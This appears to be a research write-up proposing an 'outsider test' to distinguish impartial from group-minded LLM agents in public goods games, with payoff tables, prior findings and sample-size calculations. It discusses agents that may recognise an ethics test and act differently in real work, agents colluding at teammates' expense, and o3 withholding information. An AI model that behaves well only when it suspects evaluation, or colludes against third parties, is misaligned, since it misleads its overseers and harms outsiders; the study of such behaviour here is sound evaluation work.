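| Payoff list | Own-group player gains | Other-group player loses | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost to the other group | 4 points | 5 points | −1 |
| Equal gain and loss | 3 points | 3 points | 0 |
| Lowest cost to the other group | 13 points | 8 points | +5 |

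Agents moved furthest from the equal split when the other group lost the least for each point their own group gained. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias was greatest there, and the other group also lost the most points overall. But favouritism raised the two recipients' combined points in this case, so even an agent that cared about both might accept it. Favouritism lowered the combined total only in the first row. Agents that gave the other group no weight would always have chosen the best option for their own group. When the other group lost the most per point gained, the actual agents stopped well short of that option on average, so at least some of them seem to have cared about the other group or about equality.

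Each list changed several things at once. A step along the third list usually moves 4 points to the agent's own group, while a step along the second moves only 1. So we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the smaller loss to the other group and how much from the larger gain to the agent's own.

### Stakes and observed norms

The agents in that experiment could favour their group without losing anything themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that this makes a large difference to how agents behave. Agents in two arbitrary groups split 10 points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In one version they had to give all the points away, and in the other they could keep some.

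When agents knew nothing about past play, adding group labels made GPT-4.1 mini give its own group 6.2 points more than the other group, but only 1.8 points more when it could keep points for itself. The effect shrank in all twelve models where it had been large. In GPT-4o mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5 points. Their results may therefore exaggerate how much the same agents would favour their own group if doing so meant giving up points.

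The behaviour agents had seen from others mattered more once giving meant losing points of their own. After ten rounds in which agents divided points among themselves, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by another 3.8 points, and GPT-5.6 Terra by another 7.8. Most models extended this favouritism to strangers with the same group labels. Its size depended on how Chen worded the task, and one rewording removed the effect of past play for GPT-4.1 mini.

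Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. The table shows how many more points agents gave their own group than the other group after seeing each history.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
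| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents copied the pattern they had seen, even when it disadvantaged their own group. This is hard to explain with fixed weights on insiders and outsiders. For example, GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after real play and would have looked impartial in an experiment that stopped there, but it strongly favoured its own group after seeing others do so. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

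The other group in Chen's game received fewer points but never lost any, so we don't know whether agents would copy behaviour that took points away from outsiders. If they did, a few agents that harmed an outsider could lead others to do the same, much as conditional cooperators follow each other's contributions.

Members of the other group could sometimes earn better treatment in this game by being generous. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy to it and a member of the other group had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous player. The four smallest still favoured their own group. A passive outsider can't earn better treatment this way because it has no chance to be generous.

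## How could outsider payoffs separate impartial from group-minded AI agents?

The experiments on LLM agents lack a passive outsider, but researchers could easily add one. Nobody appears to have run the test proposed here, which uses the insiders' payoffs from Delaney and Jacobson's equal-return game and varies only the amount that each outsider gains or loses. In the closest existing design, by Wang and colleagues, the gain to an agent's own group changed along with the other group's loss.

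### Four payoffs for the outsiders

Four agents are insiders, and each holds one token. An insider that keeps its token earns 2 points. If it gives the token to the group, every insider, including the giver, earns 1 point. Giving therefore leaves the giver 1 point worse off than keeping, and the other three insiders 3 points better off in total. Two outsiders make no decisions, but each token given changes each outsider's score by +1, 0, −0.5 or −3 points, depending on the condition.

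The table shows what five kinds of agent would do. The value of giving, calculated from the weights A and B as before, is in brackets. The agent that never harms has the same weights as the welfarist but refuses to give any token that reduces an outsider's payoff.

| Agent | Outsiders +1 | Outsiders 0 | Outsiders −0.5 | Outsiders −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A = 0, B = 0) | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−1) | Keeps (−1) |
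| Weak welfarist (A = B = 0.25) | Gives (+0.25) | Keeps (−0.25) | Keeps (−0.5) | Keeps (−1.75) |
| Cooperates but never harms | Gives (+3) | Gives (+1.4) | Keeps | Keeps |
| Welfarist (A = B = 0.8) | Gives (+3) | Gives (+1.4) | Gives (+0.6) | Keeps (−3.4) |
| Coalitional (A = 0.8, B = 0) | Gives (+1.4) | Gives (+1.4) | Gives (+1.4) | Gives (+1.4) |
| *Change in the total for all six* | *+4* | *+2* | *+1* | *−4* |

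Each agent gives in one more condition than the agent above it, so leaving out any condition would make two of them look the same. The +1 condition separates the selfish agent from the weak welfarist, and the 0 condition separates the weak welfarist from the agent that never harms. The −0.5 condition separates the agent that never harms from the welfarist, and the −3 condition separates the welfarist from the coalitional agent.

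### What a single cooperation score rewards

An ordinary benchmark, such as the one by Tewolde and colleagues, has no outsiders, so it corresponds to the 0 condition. In that condition, the coalitional agent ties for first with the welfarist and the agent that never harms.

Averaging cooperation rates over all four conditions would make the ranking worse. The coalitional agent would score 100 per cent, the welfarist 75, the agent that never harms 50, the weak welfarist 25 and the selfish agent 0. But if each agent played every condition once, the welfarist would add 7 points to the total for all six players, the agent that never harms 6, the weak welfarist 4 and the coalitional agent, which cooperates most often, only 3.

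Even in games without outsiders, cooperation can do more harm than good, and a good cooperator has to stop when it does. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which players risk losing their remaining money if their group misses a target. When the chance of that loss is below one half, risk-neutral players do best as a group by contributing nothing, so an agent that always pays its share wastes the group's money.

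The names in the table describe patterns of choices, and agents with different motives can share a pattern. A welfarist with a weight of 0.4 gives only in the first two conditions, as does the agent that never harms. A follow-up in which each outsider loses a tenth of a point would distinguish them, because giving would still have a value of +0.12 for this welfarist, so it would give. An agent with A = 0.8 shows the table's welfarist pattern if B is between about 0.23 and 1.4, so estimating the weight more precisely would require testing more levels of loss.

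An agent may also fit none of the patterns, because four yes-or-no choices can be combined in 16 ways and the table covers only five. An agent that tossed a coin for each choice would match one of those five about 31 per cent of the time, so a single set of four choices is weak evidence that an agent follows the pattern it matches.

### What should the agent know?

A selfish agent that expected the other insiders to copy its choice would give in every condition and look group-minded. The experimenter should therefore tell the agent in the prompt that the other three have already chosen and that two of them gave. This also prevents harm to outsiders from changing what the agent expects of its partners, a problem that made the human prisoner's dilemma experiments hard to interpret.

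The prompt should not tell agents to maximise their own points, as Tewolde and colleagues' prompts do. Other parts of a prompt can also suggest an answer. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives the example of a prompt that states a group target and a number of rounds. An agent may simply divide the target by the number of rounds and appear cooperative. A single token with two neutrally labelled options avoids that hint. Each condition also needs its own conversation, because an agent that saw all four outsider payoffs together could easily guess what the researchers were comparing.

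Some agents may keep the token because they misunderstand the game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a way to separate unwillingness from incompetence. Ten copies of a model needed information from each other to finish tasks, and they lost nothing by sharing it. The researchers told every copy to maximise the group's revenue, then automated one side of the exchange at a time.

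| Share of the best possible result | Agents ask and answer | Agents only answer requests | Agents only ask and submit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Both models did badly when left to themselves, but for different reasons. OpenAI's o3 could do the work but often failed to share what it knew, while Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was bad at asking for information and finishing tasks. Both models are now old, and the researchers ran each condition only five times per model, but the gaps are very large.

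Researchers running the outsider test could also use separate runs to ask the model what each of the six players would earn if the model gave or kept the token. They could also give the model one of the formulas behind the table and check that it reproduces the right row. A model that fails these checks should not get a score for impartiality.

The behaviour of o3 suggests a type that the table leaves out, an agent that wants to stay ahead of its partners. o3 withheld information even though doing so earned it nothing, so selfishness alone doesn't explain its behaviour. An agent of this type would keep its token in all four conditions, just as a selfish agent would. Making giving free would help to tell the two apart, because a selfish agent would then have no reason to prefer keeping the token. Lowering the cost would also help to identify agents that care about others a little. A welfarist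 with a weight of 0.1 keeps its token in every condition of the main test, but would give in the +1 condition if giving cost a tenth of a point.

### When the numbers themselves change behaviour

The test assumes that an agent responds to what a number means for the outsiders. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, give a reason to doubt this. They had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like paying in cents instead of dollars, and it shouldn't affect an agent that cares only about the payoffs. Yet across the scales, the cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent for Grok 4.20, from 44 to 68 for GPT-5.4 Nano, and from 37 to 45 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest model.

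The largest changes occurred among the smallest payoffs, many of which were fractions. The proposed test has only one fraction, in the −0.5 condition, and an agent might keep its token in that condition because of the decimal point. Multiplying every payoff by ten removes the fraction. The giver then loses 10 points, the other insiders gain 30 between them, and each outsider gains 10, gains nothing, loses 5 or loses 30, depending on the condition. Researchers should also repeat the test at other scales and trust only the patterns that appear at every scale tested.

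An agent may react to a minus sign even when the payoffs are whole numbers. A control version could use the same four numbers for points added to or removed from an account that belongs to nobody. If an agent keeps its token when contributing it would remove 30 points from that account, then keeping it in the real −3 condition is poor evidence that the agent cares about outsiders.

Prompts also need careful translation. Han and colleagues used prompts in five languages, and within each model the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told the agents to maximise their reward, so the difference may come from the wording rather than the language.

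One way to check the test is to run it on agents with known motives, but telling a model that it is selfish may not make it act selfishly. In Han and colleagues' results, Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more at every group of scales when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Giving the model an explicit formula to follow is a safer check, though it tests only whether the model can apply the formula.

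### Outsiders who lose real money

If the game is imaginary, an agent that gives in the −3 condition hurts nobody, and it may have reasoned that way. Researchers can make the losses real, as the human experiments did. They could pay people to answer a short survey, with a bonus that the agent's choice raises or lowers. At 10 cents per point on the original scale, giving one token in the −3 condition would cost the two outsiders 60 cents in total. An agent that gave in all 75 runs would cost outsiders $45.

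The agent can't verify that the people exist, so it would be useful to compare runs in which the money is real with runs in which the points are hypothetical. Experimenters would use each version in half the runs and truthfully tell the agent which one it is playing. If its choices are the same in both, later studies could do without payments. If it spares the outsiders only when it believes the money is real, the hypothetical version exaggerates its willingness to harm people.

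The outsiders' starting amounts also matter, because an envious agent might keep its token in the +1 condition and look selfish. Some people in Engel and Rockenbach's experiments similarly disliked falling behind bystanders. If each insider starts with 20 points plus the token and each outsider starts with 12, an outsider ends with between 0 and 16 points and a giver with at least 21, so no giver can fall behind an outsider. Repeating the test with richer outsiders would show whether the agent responds to their wealth.

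### An agent that recognises the test

Language models are trained on a lot of text about public goods games, so an agent may recognise the game and imitate a textbook answer. It would then probably behave much the same in all four conditions. An agent that recognises a test of its ethics is a harder problem, because it may spare the outsiders when the harm is obvious, and so produce the welfarist's pattern, but behave differently in real work.

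Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study of collusion but did not measure how often their agents suspected a test. They used realistic tasks and simulations that unfold differently each time, both of which earlier research had associated with less suspicion. The outsider test could also be set in an office, where four departments decide whether to release part of their budgets for a shared scheduling system that delays appointments at two clinics. Researchers could write many such stories and ask separate copies of the model how likely each one is to be a test. If the agent is considerate toward outsiders only in the stories those copies rate as likely tests, its score should not count as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

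### Whom does the agent work for?

Many agents will act for a user, who may reasonably expect loyalty. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in social dilemmas, agents that serve their own users competently can together produce poor outcomes for everyone.

If the agent represents one of the four insiders, giving lowers its user's payoff by a point in every condition, so loyalty to that user favours always keeping the token. This can explain the selfish pattern. Loyalty can't justify the coalitional pattern, because an agent that gives in the −3 condition spends its user's money to help three other insiders and hurts two outsiders. Researchers should run the test both with and without a user and report the two results separately.

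Loyalty is a stronger defence if the agent works for all four insiders, as it might for a trade association. Each token it gives then earns its client 2 points and takes up to 6 from the outsiders. In the −3 condition, an agent that values an outsider's point at more than a third of a client's point would keep the token, and one that thinks only of its client would give it. The test would show how much harm an agent is willing to do for a client, even if people disagree about how much it should do.

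### A harmless way to help the group

In the −3 condition, an agent may give reluctantly because it has no other way to help its fellow insiders. Aaldering and Böhm found that a missing option can hide people's motives, which suggests adding a way to help insiders without harming outsiders.

Suppose a second pool also takes 1 point from the giver, but gives the other insiders 2 points instead of 3 and does not affect the outsiders. The next table includes a reluctant agent that gives outsiders a small weight. The values are again in points, and keeping the token is worth 0.

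| Agent | Harmless pool | Harmful pool | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A = 0, B = 0) | −1 | −1 | Keeps |
| Coalitional (A = 0.8, B = 0) | +0.6 | +1.4 | Harmful pool |
| Reluctant (A = 0.8, B = 0.2) | +0.6 | +0.2 | Harmless pool |
| Welfarist (A = 0.8, B = 0.8) | +0.6 | −3.4 | Harmless pool |

The reluctant agent contributes in all four conditions of the main test, so it looks coalitional there. It chooses the harmless pool when it can. Any agent with A = 0.8 and B above about 0.13 would do the same.

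Researchers should also try a harmless pool that pays the other insiders the full 3 points. As in Halevy's game, an agent that consistently chose the harmful pool would then seem to want the outsiders to lose.

### Before and after repeated matches

An agent's first choice may not predict what it does after weeks of working with the same partners. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment, people initially showed restraint towards the outsider, but this disappeared from around the eighth match. An AI version should therefore run for at least 20 matches.

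Even selfish agents may cooperate in repeated play, so researchers should not rely on choices during the matches. They should give agents the four-payoff test before and after the matches, with the record of play still available to the agents in the second test. Some agents should play matches in which giving harms outsiders, and others matches in which it doesn't. If both groups become more willing to give in the −3 condition, they have probably learned to cooperate or copied their partners. If agents from the harmful matches change more, getting used to the harm may have weakened their restraint.

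### How many runs would it take?

Suppose that harm to outsiders lowers the share of agents that give from 47 to 25 per cent, matching the fall in average contributions that Delaney and Jacobson found with outsiders in the same room. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent runs in each condition is approximately

7.85 × [0.47 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ (0.47 − 0.25)² ≈ 71

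A slightly more exact formula gives 74, so about 75 runs per condition would be enough, or 300 across all four. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 47 per cent versus 37 per cent, would take many more, about 380 runs per condition.

These numbers assume independent runs, and 75 copies of one model answering the same prompt are not independent evidence about how it behaves in general. They share whatever the wording does to the model's choice. If the correlation between choices made under the same wording is 0.3, then 75 runs of one prompt are worth only about three independent ones:

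75 ÷ (1 + 74 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2

Five runs of each of 33 different wordings, 165 runs in total, would give as much information as 75 independent runs. Using every wording in all four conditions would further reduce the number of runs needed, because any effect a wording has equally on all four cancels out when they are compared.

Interaction between agents creates the same problem. Han and colleagues recorded 20 decisions in each game, ten by each player, but treated each game as one observation when they calculated margins of error. In repeated matches where agents keep changing partners, the whole session would count as one observation. Seventy-five sessions per condition should still be enough to detect a fall from 47 to 25 per cent, because a session's average can't vary more than a single yes-or-no choice with the same mean.

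This is feasible with AI agents. A session of eight agents playing 20 matches of about four rounds produces about 640 decisions. Running 75 sessions in which cooperation harms outsiders and 75 in which it doesn't would produce about 96,000 decisions, less than half the 200,000 that Han and colleagues collected.

### Would the scores predict harm in realistic tasks?

A test of impartiality is useful only if it helps predict what agents do outside the test. The validation study would measure how much harm agents do to third parties in realistic tasks, and check whether the outsider test predicts that harm better than an ordinary cooperation score does.

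Nakamura and colleagues' simulated workplaces would be a good starting point. In the hospital task, researchers could add a clinic that no agent represents, and make some of the plans that suit the hospitals leave the clinic short of beds. They should measure the clinic's loss from what the agents do, because the agents' conversations may be misleading. Across 19 models, how collusive the agents' messages sounded had a weak negative correlation with how much the colluding pair gained over its teammates (−0.24 without an instruction to favour the pair and −0.14 with one).

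Each model would also do the task in a version where the same plans do not harm the clinic, because a skilled team may do more harm than a clumsy one just by carrying out its plans more successfully. The researchers would first predict the clinic's loss from the model's performance in the harmless version and its ordinary cooperation score. They would then add the results of the outsider test, especially how much less often the model contributed in the −3 condition than in the 0 condition, and check whether this improved predictions for models that were not used to fit them.

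*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Daniel Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted whether models would succeed at tasks from the abilities those tasks required, then added measures of the models' tendencies. Adding a measure of the tendency to answer without knowing the answer improved the predictions on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the text. The outsider test should likewise improve predictions mainly on tasks where agents can gain at someone else's expense, and a study of it should also include tasks where they can't.

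The battery's separate questions for cooperativeness, altruism, benevolence and universalism could serve as alternative predictors. Romero and colleagues have so far checked only how well a model could recover the intended rating of each question. The model matched the rating exactly for 31 per cent of the questions and came within one level for 83 per cent. If a few of these questions predicted harm to the clinic as well as the outsider test did, they could replace it and take less work to run.

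Research on people doesn't settle whether a general measure of kindness would be enough to tell impartial agents from group-minded ones. *Prosociality in the economic dictator game is associated with less parochialism* reports a link between generosity in that game and attitudes towards other groups. In Aaldering and Böhm's game, however, social value orientation was almost unrelated to giving that harmed the other group.

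The main limitation may be the small number of models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, based on a correlation of 0.16 across eight models. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Nineteen models would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.6, while a correlation of 0.4 would require 47. Even more could be needed, because models from the same developer may behave alike. Researchers could get more variety by training several versions of each model to treat outsiders differently, as long as they measured each version's behaviour to check that the training had worked.

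Researchers should publish the tasks and the method of analysis before collecting any results. Otherwise they could keep adding tasks until the outsider test seemed to work. If the test doesn't improve predictions about new models, even in tasks where cooperation hurts outsiders, there would be little reason to use it to decide which agents to trust.
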